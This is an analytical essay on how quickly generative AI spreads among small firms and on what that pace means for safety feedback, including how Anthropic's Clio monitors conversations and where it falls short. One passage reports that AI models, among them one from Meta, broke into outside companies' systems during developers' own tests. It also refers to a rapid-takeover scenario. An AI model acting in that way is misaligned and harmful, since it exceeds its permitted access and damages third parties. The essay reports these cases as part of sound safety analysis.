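Measured by first use, generative AI is now spreading faster among workers than the PC did. About 37 percent of workers used it on the job in August 2025, not quite three years after ChatGPT's release, compared with 25 percent for computers at a similar age. Others see AI spreading at about the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* describes generative AI adoption as being as rapid as that of PCs in the 1980s, a comparison that is now out of date for first use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build an argument about safety on a similar view.

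The case that generative AI is spreading at the usual pace is stronger for how heavily people use it than for how many people use it. In late 2024, 45 percent of adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 1 to 7 percent of all work hours. That is still fast compared with electric motors, which supplied about 5 percent of factory horsepower 16 years after their first use. However, an hour in which someone consults a chatbot is much weaker evidence of dependence than a machine that runs on electricity.

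On this evidence, small firms are starting to use AI faster than factories switched to motors or people took up PCs, and about as fast as people went online. It is unknown whether they will also reorganise their work around it faster, because the Census Bureau has measured those changes in detail only once under the new wording. If a repeat of the supplement found that the share of firms using AI that had changed nothing had fallen from 64 percent to, say, 40 percent within two years, firms would be reorganising around AI much faster than factories did around motors.

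## Testing the claim that early adopters have a brief advantage

Consultants and software suppliers often tell businesses that adopting AI soon will give them an edge, but only until everyone has it. *The Second Mover Advantage* (Levin, Tretiakov and Wagner, 2026), written for the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), sets out one of the fullest versions of this argument. It says the window of opportunity is open but "will not stay open much longer". BCG sells AI consulting, so it earns more if clients hurry, as do many others who repeat the claim. The claim could still be true, but this incentive is a reason to look closely at the evidence.

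Levin and colleagues express the reward from investing in AI as a formula:

net reward = value realisation × differentiation − cost of entry

Value realisation is how much of AI's possible benefit a company actually gets, and differentiation is how far this sets it apart from competitors. The claim is that companies investing before 2025 paid too much for tools that weren't ready, and that those investing from 2027 will get good, cheap tools that no longer set them apart. The best time falls between the two, hence the term "second-mover advantage". If the reward is value realisation times differentiation, minus cost, then invented scores from 0 to 1 might give 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.32 for investing before 2025, 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.38 for 2026, and 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.04 for 2027 onwards.

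BCG has data for the cost curve. The price of running a capable model fell from about $30 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2021 to 25 cents or less. The rest is a sketch, and BCG labels the curves "directionally illustrative". Its strongest evidence is that companies using AI throughout a process are more than four times as likely to report a significant effect on profit as those still running pilots. But a company whose pilot makes money has good reason to expand it, so profit could be a cause of wider use as well as a result. BCG's European survey also covered only executives at companies with at least 100 employees, or 500 in the largest countries.

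For small firms, the claim holds only if four things are true:

- Firms that adopt AI gain from it.
- Most of their rivals don't have that gain yet.
- The gain shrinks when rivals adopt.
- Rivals will adopt soon.

### Advantages that fade and advantages that grow

People often confuse the claim that early adopters have a brief advantage with the opposite claim, that early gains build on each other until latecomers can't catch up. Levin and colleagues mix the two when they say that the last companies to invest will get the same capabilities at roughly the same cost, but also that these companies face a loss of competitiveness that is "hard to reverse". If latecomers can buy the same capabilities at roughly the same cost, their loss should end soon after they adopt. Owners who haven't adopted can take their time if the advantage is brief, but should worry if it keeps growing.

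There is some evidence, mostly from larger firms, that an early adopter's advantage can grow. Chatterji and colleagues found that the first public companies to buy ChatGPT Enterprise were more highly valued than others and had more intangible assets, such as software and know-how. The researchers warn that generative AI could widen the gaps between firms even if everyone can buy the same model. But these companies were ahead before they adopted, so the finding doesn't show that AI caused their lead. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that firms whose earlier investments gave them digital systems and skills were more likely to adopt generative AI. This shows that adopting one technology leads to adopting another, but not that early profits lead to later ones. The paper also identifies adopters through job advertisements that mention generative AI, which would miss most small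 firms that use AI, since hardly any AI users in the Census supplement had hired someone with AI skills.

The general theory comes from *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, which describes three ways for a firm to stay ahead after moving first. It can learn or patent a better method, secure something scarce such as a good site, or win customers who then find it a nuisance to switch. A chatbot subscription provides none of these directly, because the supplier will sell the same one to competitors. It might help indirectly, for example if a garage that answers enquiries at night wins customers who stay for years. The paper also lists disadvantages of moving first. Later firms can copy what worked for less than the pioneer spent, and can wait until it is clearer which technology will last.

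Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis questioned the evidence for first-mover advantages in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993). Many earlier studies had looked only at surviving companies, some of which wrongly described themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis used historical records on about 500 brands in 50 product categories to include pioneers that had disappeared. Nearly half of the pioneers had failed, and the companies that led the market early in its growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Golder and Tellis studied new products, not tools that anyone can buy, but case studies of successful AI users have the same weakness as the earlier studies, because they rarely include firms that tried AI and gained nothing.

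Jay Barney and Martin Reeves, writing for BCG's own think tank, the BCG Henderson Institute, argue that the steam engine, the electric motor and the personal computer rarely gave individual companies a lasting advantage, because almost every company had to adopt them. They expect generative AI to remove more advantages than it creates, although it may strengthen an advantage that rivals can't use AI to copy. They accept that some early movers gained in the short term, so their argument supports the claim of a brief advantage and contradicts only the claim that the advantage grows.

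Fast progress also gives firms a reason to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can wait, run a pilot or deploy a full system. In the model, better technology makes AI more valuable but also strengthens the case for postponing anything the company can't undo. Suppose a custom booking system costs $6,000 today and would save $4,000 a year, and a ready-made one will do the same job next year for $1,000. Waiting loses $4,000 in savings but cuts the price by $5,000. The case for waiting matters little for a $30 subscription that an owner can cancel at any time, but a lot for a firm about to rebuild its operations around one supplier's product.

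### Do small firms gain from AI?

The most direct evidence comes from a field experiment in Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The businesses included poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

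The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the owners an assistant built on GPT-4, available through WhatsApp. Owners could ask it anything about their business and would get three to five suggestions, each with an explanation. The other half received standard business guides, which almost nobody mentioned using. Offering help to both groups reduced the risk that only the owners with the assistant would exaggerate their results to please the researchers.

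Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners three times beforehand and four times in the two months or so afterwards, and combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index. They estimated that the assistant raised the index by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, a measure of how much the businesses varied. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.16, so the experiment found no clear average effect.

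The average combined gains for some owners with losses for others, a split the researchers had planned in advance to look for. Owners whose businesses had been performing above the median did about 15 percent better with the assistant, while the others did about 8 percent worse. The later published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the second group's loss at nearly 10 percent.

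The loss among weaker businesses is more certain than the gain among stronger ones. In the appendix to the published version, Otis and colleagues adjust their results for having tested several groups at once. The adjusted p-value is 0.02 for the weaker businesses and 0.09 for the stronger ones. This is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance if the assistant did nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

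Weaker and stronger businesses asked the assistant similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Among weaker businesses, 39 percent of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and the share was about 12 points higher among those with it. Cutting prices lowers revenue unless it brings in enough extra customers. Owners of stronger businesses more often described changes that fitted their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise alongside AI, and that some evidence suggests human coaches can help provide it.

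GPT-4 in 2023 was much weaker than today's models, and newer ones may give less harmful advice. But they still can't see the shop or its customers, so the owner has to choose between plausible suggestions. About 36 percent of the owners, split roughly evenly between the two groups, already used ChatGPT at least once a week, so the experiment measured the effect of one particular assistant, not the difference between using AI and never using it.

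*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), a more recent trial of 515 high-growth startups, found much larger gains but tested a different intervention. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every startup received access to leading AI models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general business practice.

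The startups that studied the cases found 44 percent more uses for AI, completed 12 percent more tasks and had 1.9 times the revenue of the others. Since both groups had AI, the trial shows the value of knowing where to use it rather than the value of adopting it. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. If ten startups each earned $10,000 and one rose to $100,000 while the rest stayed the same, total revenue would be 1.9 times as high, even though nine of the ten had gained nothing.

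Online shops may have an easier time, because a platform can use AI on their behalf. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments on an online retail platform in which generative AI raised sales by 0 to 16.3 percent, depending on the use. Small and new sellers often seemed to gain more than large, established ones, but most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiments didn't test how rivals would respond, so the higher sales aren't necessarily an advantage over other sellers.

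Outside experiments, most firms notice little effect from AI. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three. These expectations deserve some caution because, in a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study described by TechInformed, early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

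An early adopter can fall behind at first. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied AI in US manufacturing between 2017 and 2021 and found that it reduced productivity and profitability in the short run, before longer-term gains. The losses were concentrated in older businesses. The firms in the study were changing production lines rather than subscribing to chatbots, so the dip should be much smaller for most small firms. But if a firm does reorganise its work, rivals may catch up before the gains arrive.

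BCG's own figures are consistent with this. Levin and colleagues report that only 5 percent of companies get value from AI at scale and that 60 percent see minimal returns despite heavy investment. They take this as a sign that a company can still stand out, but it equally suggests that most companies that adopt AI gain little.

### What happens when rivals adopt too

A simple example shows how competition could end an early adopter's advantage. A bookkeeper charges $300 for a job that takes six hours, or $50 an hour. AI cuts the job to four hours, and for a while the bookkeeper earns $75 an hour. Then other bookkeepers adopt AI and undercut each other until the price falls to $200. The first bookkeeper is back at $50 an hour, and the saving has gone to the customers. A bookkeeper who still takes six hours now earns about $33 an hour, down from $50.

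Some freelancers in Bangladesh who sell their services through online platforms describe something similar in interviews for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). They say that prices fell once competitors and clients had the same tools, although none said that their own use had lowered their prices. One participant's work lost value because a client believed that AI could do it, whether or not that was true. An advantage can therefore disappear before rivals adopt AI, if customers start using it themselves or expect a discount. The paper presents this as an idea to test rather than a measured effect.

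The best-known statistical evidence comes from Impink and Wright's *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools?* (2025), which compared software startups that used generative AI in product development with similar ones that didn't. Those using it raised 15 percent less funding, and the shortfall was greatest in competitive markets where many similar startups had adopted AI. But startups that aimed at broad markets and adopted the technology within six months of its release raised 30 percent more.

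That is close to what the claim predicts, since the benefit appears among early adopters and the disadvantage where many rivals have adopted. However, a later version, *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, describes the result as applying to open-source AI used in open product development, where outsiders can see and copy the work. The result may not extend to uses that are harder to inspect, such as a hairdresser's booking system. The startups also chose whether and when to adopt, and matching them on recorded characteristics can't rule out other differences, such as more ambitious founders.

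Funding is also an awkward measure of success. In the trial by Kim and colleagues, the startups that studied AI cases needed 39.5 percent less outside capital even though their revenue was much higher. If AI lets a startup build its product with less money, raising 15 percent less could be a sign of efficiency, but it could also mean that investors saw nothing special about the startup.

Another study of startup funding, *Generative AI and Firm-level Productivity* (2024), is more encouraging. It uses the release of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, to compare startups that develop software with similar ones. Startups affected by the release received their first funding about 20 percent sooner. The paper argues that a tool available to everyone can still give an advantage to founders skilled at using it. The two results are compatible, because a startup can raise money sooner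 but raise less of it.

Research on larger companies suggests that adopting AI faster helps only up to a point. *“First-mover” or “Fast-follower”?* (He and Li, 2026) studied companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges from 2000 to 2023. It measured competitive advantage partly by comparing each company's Lerner index with that of its industry. The index is the share of a price left after the cost of producing one more unit, so a company that sells something for $10 and could make another for $8 has an index of 0.2. The study found an inverted U, in which companies that adopted AI at a moderate pace did better than both slow and very fast adopters.

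The curve was flatter, and its turning point shifted, in companies with more digital assets and more executives who knew about IT. This fits BCG's argument that being first can be a mistake. It is weaker evidence about small firms or generative AI, because the companies were all listed and almost all of the period was before ChatGPT. It also doesn't show that an advantage faded as rivals adopted, since going too fast can hurt a company simply through expensive mistakes.

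The Kenyan experiment couldn't test this either, because few competitors had a similar assistant. In their appendix, Otis and colleagues warn that the results might not hold if many more businesses used AI. Firms might all improve in the same way and compete harder on price, which would lower profits, or good practices might spread and help everyone. Holtz estimates that the assistant costs only a few dollars per person once built, so rivals could easily get one.

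A better test would vary how many competitors have AI. Researchers could give an AI assistant to one in ten bakeries in some towns and eight in ten in others, choosing both the towns and the bakeries at random. If the advantage is real but brief, bakeries with AI should gain most in towns where few others have it. In towns where most have it, bakeries without it should lose customers or have to cut prices. No trial of generative AI described here has used this design.

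### How many rivals already use AI

If each rival decides independently, the chance that none of them uses AI is:

(1 − adoption rate) ^ number of rivals

At the national rate of 24.6 percent in early October 2026, the chance that none of ten rivals uses AI is 0.754¹⁰, or about 6 percent. The table below repeats the calculation for several sectors. The last column shows how long it would take for half of firms to use AI if the logistic slope were 0.5 a year, roughly the national pace, and every firm could eventually adopt. The newest rates for information, finance and retail come from the U.S. Census Bureau's article of May 2026, and the health care rate comes from Kent Applied. The May dates in the table mark the end of data collection, and the October dates mark the end of the two weeks that firms reported on.

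| Firms | Date of rate | Using AI (%) | Chance that none of ten rivals uses AI (%) | Years from that date until half use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 3 May 2026 | 39.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Finance and insurance | 3 May 2026 | 33.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Health care and social assistance | 4 October 2026 | 27.6 | 4 | 1.9 |
| All sectors | 4 October 2026 | 24.6 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Retail | 3 May 2026 | about 14 | 22 | 3.6 |
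| Accommodation and food services | 3 May 2026 | 8.4 | 42 | 4.8 |

On these figures, half of information businesses will use AI by early 2027, and half of retailers by the end of 2029. The May rates are already out of date. If both sectors have kept up with the national increase since then, use had reached about 46 percent in information and 18 percent in retail by October. The chance that none of a retailer's ten rivals uses AI would then be about 14 percent instead of 22.

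Being the only user is a very strict test, though. At the national rate, an owner with ten rivals can expect two or three of them to use AI, and the chance that more than half do is under 2 percent. So an owner who adopts today is very unlikely to be the only user, but almost certain to be using AI when most rivals are not.

The number of rivals matters as much as the adoption rate. If a firm has three rivals instead of ten, the chance that none of them uses AI is 43 percent at the national adoption rate and 64 percent at the retail rate of 14 percent. A village garage might well be the only one nearby using AI. A translator who competes online with thousands of others has no chance of being the only user, even if translators adopt AI slowly.

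Rivals also don't decide independently. Firms in the same trade do similar work, use the same suppliers and talk to each other, so AI users tend to cluster by trade. Suppose the adoption rate were 40 percent in half of all trades and 9.2 percent in the other half, which keeps the average at 24.6 percent. The chance that none of ten rivals in the same trade uses AI would then average about 19 percent, three times what it would be if rivals decided independently. Nearly all of those cases would be in the trades with the lower adoption rate.

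A higher adoption rate can push the answer the other way. In the Census rates that Willison calculated, AI use is much more common among the largest firms than the smallest, so a higher rate applies when a corner shop's rival is a supermarket chain. The Census Bureau probably also misses some use by employees. At the 50 percent rate among Ramp's small business customers, the chance that none of ten rivals uses AI is about one in a thousand. Ramp's customers are unusual, but a new software company's competitors may be much like them.

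### How long the window might last

BCG's dates don't fit small firms. Levin and colleagues say the window starts to close in 2027, when the capability becomes universal. At a slope of 0.5, the national adoption rate would rise from about 27 percent at the start of 2027 to 38 percent at the end. For finance, human resources and procurement, BCG expects the best time to invest in AI to come much later, in 18 to 36 months, which means 2028 or 2029.

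The sector dates are also rough. The Census Bureau found no significant change in AI use in the information and finance sectors between December and May. Adoption may have stalled, or the samples from each sector may be too small to show growth. If 400 information businesses answer in each wave (an assumed figure), the 90 percent margin of error on the difference between two waves is nearly six percentage points, which is more than the roughly five points that a slope of 0.5 would have added.

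Firms' plans imply a slower pace in the information sector. About 42 percent of its businesses expected to use AI within six months, up from the 39.7 percent already using it. At that pace, half of them would use AI in a little over two years, instead of 10 months. Firms' forecasts from that spring turned out too low for the country as a whole, so the actual time may be between the two. In health care, where newer figures exist, AI use rose from 18.1 to 27.6 percent between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, a slope of about 0.6.

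These dates are for first use, and the window for deeper use is probably much longer. Only 15 percent of AI users in the Census supplement had built new workflows. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18 percent of firms used AI, so about 2.7 percent of all firms had built them. In the winter of 2025–26, an owner with ten independent rivals had a 76 percent chance that none of them had done so. If the gains come from reorganising work, as the trial with 515 startups suggests, most small firms that reorganise are still early.

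But they may not stay ahead for long. The startups benefited partly from case studies about other companies, and the programme lasted only ten weeks. If a rival can learn the method from a workshop, the advantage may end once someone offers one locally. Knowledge that depends on a firm's own customers and records takes longer to copy.

Even a long window can bring little benefit, and this may be true for many of the owners who call AI "not applicable". If AI would save a barber only half an hour a week, the only barber in town with AI gains no more than that, whether the others take one year or ten to catch up. Where most firms have no good use for AI, adoption may also never reach half, so the 3.6 years for retail could be far too short.

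### What firms believe about their rivals

Rivals might adopt faster if they realised how many others already had. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, tested this with about 3,000 Italian firms in a regular Bank of Italy survey. They asked each firm what share of similar competitors used AI and robotics, told a random half the true figures for their sector and size, and then compared the two groups' plans for 2027.

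Firms badly underestimated how many of their competitors had adopted AI and robots. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* gives an average error of 24.6 percentage points across the two technologies, which matches the US adoption rate only by coincidence. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *What Sparks Tech Adoption?*, about 93 percent of firms guessed too low for at least one of the two, although guesses were generally closer for AI than for robots.

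Seeing the real figures made firms more likely to plan to use robots. Of the firms that saw them, 44.3 percent planned to use robots by 2027, compared with 37.6 percent of the others. Plans to use AI barely changed, and Cullen and colleagues report no significant effect on them.

The researchers suggest that one reason is that about half the firms already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase. That can't be the full explanation, because the other half had no such plans and could have changed their minds. The researchers also suggest that robots are an established technology, so a competitor's robots are good evidence that robots are profitable. Many firms are still experimenting with AI, so a competitor's subscription is weak evidence that it is worth having.

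Early adopters who think they are ahead may be wrong, because they probably underestimate how many competitors use AI. But learning that other firms use AI doesn't seem to make owners rush to adopt it. That could change once they see competitors offering lower prices or faster service, which are more persuasive than an adoption rate. The researchers recorded owners' plans and have not checked which firms carried them out.

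### Which small firms have a brief advantage

The evidence best supports the claim for firms that were already doing well and that use AI for problems specific to their business. The stronger Kenyan businesses probably gained, and the most successful startups gained a great deal from finding more uses for AI. It is less certain how long these gains last. They are likely to end soonest in work that customers can easily compare and buy online, such as translation or simple software, where prices can fall as soon as a few competitors charge less.

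Adopting early may be a disadvantage for a struggling business. The weaker Kenyan businesses lost money with the same assistant that seemed to help the stronger ones. A struggling owner has more to gain from advice on which suggestions to ignore than from adopting a few months before competitors. There is also little evidence about ordinary local firms, such as plumbers and cafés in the United States, because no experiment here has tested whether AI raises their profits.

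Slow uptake doesn't show that early adopters gain an advantage. Suppose 14 percent of firms in each of two trades use AI. In the first trade, the users earn 10 percent more than before and the other owners haven't noticed. In the second, the users earn nothing extra and the other owners have sensibly ignored it. The window for early adopters looks the same in both trades, but only the first offers an advantage. Renewal rates would help distinguish the two cases, since owners who gain from a tool are more likely to keep paying for it. The strongest test would be to give AI to some firms at random and compare their profits with those of the rest.

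## Working out what the speed means for safety feedback

About three quarters of small US employers don't yet use AI, by the Census Bureau's count, so most could still benefit from other firms' bad experiences. For that to happen, developers need deployment-stage safety feedback, meaning information about an AI system's failures that comes from real use and reaches someone able to correct them. Slow adoption allows more time for this feedback to arrive, but doesn't ensure that anyone sends it.

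### From a failure to a fix

Take a small letting agency whose software supplier has added a chatbot, built on a large developer's model, to answer tenants' questions. Now and then the chatbot gives the wrong notice period. Several things have to happen before it stops:

1. The agency uses the chatbot.
2. The chatbot gives a wrong answer.
3. Someone notices.
4. Someone reports it.
5. An engineer finds the cause.
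6. The engineer makes a fix.
7. The fix reaches the agency and everyone else with the same problem.

Small firms are bad at noticing AI errors because they rarely have anything to check an answer against. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a contrasting case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). The health software company Epic made a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing. A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, so it can discover such a failure. The letting agency has no record of the right answer to each enquiry, and a tenant who leaves a month early because of a wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong.

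Owners catch some errors, and accuracy was a common complaint in the Federal Reserve Banks' survey, but they don't necessarily report the errors they catch. A large company has technical staff and perhaps a contact at the developer, while the agency has a thumbs-down button and a support address. Reporting takes time and mostly helps other people, so a busy owner will usually correct the letter and carry on. A frustrated owner can cancel the subscription without explaining why. An employee who uses a personal account may not even tell the owner about the error.

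A report from the agency would go to the software supplier first. The cause could be the model, the supplier's instructions to it, or an out-of-date document the model looked up. If the supplier fixes its own instructions and tells nobody, the same failure can continue in other suppliers' products. Reports probably often take this longer route through a supplier, because many small employers use AI that came with products they already had.

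If firms notice 40 percent of failures and report a quarter of those, and suppliers pass on half of the reports, the developer learns of one failure in twenty (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.05). The percentages are invented, but they show how individually reasonable figures can multiply to a low rate.

### How many uses it takes

If a failure occurs with probability p each time someone uses a system, the chance of seeing it at least once in N uses is:

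1 − (1 − p)^N

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a 95 percent chance of occurring at least once in about 30,000 uses. If only one failure in twenty is reported, a 95 percent chance of at least one report takes about 600,000 uses. A single report may not persuade an engineer that there is a pattern, and a 95 percent chance of at least five reports takes about 1.8 million uses.

The United States has about 6.4 million small employers. If a quarter of them each used AI twenty times in a 40-hour week, together they would pass 600,000 uses in under an hour. However, many failures are specific to one task, such as working out notice periods under one state's law, and few firms may do that task.

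| Uses of AI for the task each week | Failure occurs | Someone reports it | Five reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 15 weeks | 6 years | 18 years |
| 20,000 | 11 days | 7 months | 21 months |
| 2 million | Under 3 hours | 2 days | 6 days |

Each entry is the time needed for a 95 percent chance. The formula treats uses as independent, which is optimistic because one firm asking the same question 1,000 times learns much less about rare failures than 1,000 firms each asking their own.

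Slow uptake limits how many firms a failure can affect, but it also delays evidence about safety, especially from unusual settings. Early users' experience is a poor guide to the problems later firms will have. Few restaurants use AI so far, for example, so a problem with allergen lists could go unnoticed while software companies use the same model without trouble.

### What happens while the fix is on its way

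With a logistic slope of 0.5, the odds of adoption rise by a factor of e^0.25, or about 1.28, in six months. Starting from 25 percent:

1/3 × 1.28 ≈ 0.43, and 0.43 / 1.43 ≈ 30 percent

If a fix takes six months, about a fifth more firms, or roughly 320,000 more small employers, are using AI by the time it arrives. That increase is manageable, but heavier use by existing users could add much more exposure. Chatterji and colleagues found fourfold growth in text at existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers, which works out at about two and a half times every six months. Those are large workplaces, and small firms may be slower, but counting adopters can clearly miss most of the growth in exposure.

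A single product can also spread much faster than AI use among firms. CNA (2026) reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's AI agent, in a month and a half. A fix that took six months would have arrived more than four months after Muse reached 10 million accounts.

Having an account isn't the same as using it regularly. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), warns that "deployment is not diffusion". ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had apparently grown only to 200 million. The essay attributes the early rush to curious people who will try anything with enough buzz around it. That is a good reason not to treat Muse's numbers as evidence that working habits have changed. But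 even people who only try an agent briefly face a safety risk, because it acts on their behalf and can do damage the first day they use it.

A new model can also reach people faster than firms first adopt generative AI. Most small firms use hosted models, which run on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, so the developer can replace a model for all its users at once. A firm that took three years to try a chatbot can get a new model overnight without deciding to.

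A developer can get around users' slow habits by changing a default, as OpenAI did with its "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day, according to the follow-up essay. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly present this figure as evidence of slow diffusion. But use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switcher that chose the model automatically.

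Central hosting helps with fixes too, since a corrected model can reach everyone just as fast. However, some software suppliers stay on a fixed version of a model for months, and a firm that runs an open model on its own computer has to install any update itself. Hosting also speeds up only the last step, delivering the fix, and doesn't help with errors that nobody has reported.

### What developers can see without reports

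Developers can look for problems without waiting for complaints, because conversations with a hosted model pass through their systems. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to study conversations with its model Claude without staff reading them. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The tool then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio put 94 percent in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

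Clio can find things that nobody thought to look for. When Anthropic released a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, staff used Clio to watch for unexpected problems and refined their safety measures as a result. They also found that the company's automatic safety filters were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with their CVs, few of whom would have known what to report.

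But Clio is better suited to finding misuse than to finding mistakes that users believed, because it analyses conversations and not what happens afterwards. If the letting agent accepts the wrong notice period and says thank you, the conversation looks like a success. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio isn't useful for identifying rare behaviours, however serious, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

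Clio's privacy rules also make problems at small firms harder to detect. Its definition of private information includes anything that could identify a small organisation, and the paper's example is a 15-person business. The standard version also discards small clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy protections, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example cut-off. A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000, so it would be discarded even if every case landed in the same cluster. In a sample of a million, it would appear about 100 times and could be kept. These cut-offs don't apply when Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, where a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

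The published results also leave out business customers, covering only people on the free and individual paid plans. Those people probably include many sole owners, but not firms on team plans or firms that reach Claude through another company's software. For safety investigations, Anthropic also examines part of the traffic from its API, the connection that other companies' software uses, though some customers have agreements that exclude their data. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) analyzed how firms use the API, so business use can evidently be studied.

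In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups put their own questions to the tool, now called Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026). Each group could publish its findings even if Anthropic disliked them. The data again excluded team, enterprise and API customers. Claude answers the researchers' question about every conversation, and the pilot showed that a badly worded question can lead it to put conversations in the wrong category. Since the researchers can't read the conversations, they have little chance of spotting the error.

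*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes another way to monitor use, with classifiers that check only the AI's responses for features linked to psychological harm. It warns that detecting a risk factor is not evidence that any particular user was harmed. The same would be true of a classifier for doubtful tax advice. A developer could use it to decide where to look, but someone would still have to ask the firms what happened.

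### The argument that slow diffusion gives society time

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that slow diffusion helps with safety. It runs roughly as follows:

- AI does good or harm mainly when people deploy it, not when developers build it.
- Deployment in important work spreads slowly, over decades, because people, organisations and laws change slowly.
- A system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones.
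- Society therefore has time to spot problems and adapt, whatever happens to the models' abilities.

The main weakness of the first premise is that some failures happen before any customer is involved. In 2026 several developers, including Meta, disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies' systems during the developers' own tests, as CNN (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing forecasts of AI's future, points out that in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, superintelligence emerges in a research lab in relative isolation. Slow uptake by small firms gives no protection in that case. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a system's power depends on the access people give it, which outsiders can limit. That answer is weaker for a model that has already broken into another company's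 computers than for one that has no customers yet.

The second premise is about important work, so the adoption rate alone can't test it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks. In their follow-up, they cite a survey of American doctors in which the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

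A newer study by a Stanford laboratory, one of the groups in Anthropic's pilot, found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations, more than earlier research had suggested. The researchers counted work as consequential if it affected other people or was hard to undo, and found it most often where people wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. Small firms need a lot of this guidance and often can't afford it. In nearly three quarters of conversations, though, people directed the work, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote. The study counted conversations rather than people, relied on Claude to classify them, and has no earlier round for comparison. It shows that consequential use is common among Claude's users, but not how fast it has grown.

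Future systems could also weaken the second premise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the opposing view, in which very capable systems learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that slow their own adoption. The paper calls the current evidence mixed. So far, most firms using AI have changed nothing about their business to do so, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

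Trust in a system is more likely to build gradually at a hospital or an airline than at a firm with four staff. A hospital has to satisfy a committee and a regulator, and it fears lawsuits. The owner of a small firm can move from drafting advertisements to drafting employment contracts with the same chatbot in one evening, without asking anyone's permission. The contracts may well be fine, but no one will have tested the chatbot on that kind of work first.

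*AI as Normal Technology* recommends that governments monitor AI use and failures, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report harmful events, rather than assume that the time will be used well. It also acknowledges that regulation can lag even if diffusion never speeds up, and calls the adoption rate of new AI applications "a key metric to track". A critic could accept all of this and still reject the comparison with older technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that a change can be slow and still be different in kind from earlier ones. In that case society would have the time, but the history of electricity and the internet might not be a good guide to using it.

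### When it is worth learning from use

Two economic models reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether society should slow adoption to learn about a technology's dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that these dangers come to light with time, however many industries use the technology, and that some industries can't go back once they have switched. Under these assumptions, it makes sense to adopt gradually and speed up only as the chance of disaster falls. Faster improvement can even justify slower adoption, because the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities.

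Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only by using the technology. The model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals that period's adoption rate. The table applies the model to invented numbers: a benefit of 1 from full use in each period, damage of 3 if the technology is harmful, a 30 percent chance that it is, and a second period that counts for 90 percent as much as the first.

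| Adoption in the first period (%) | Expected value if society can stop | Expected value if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.19 |

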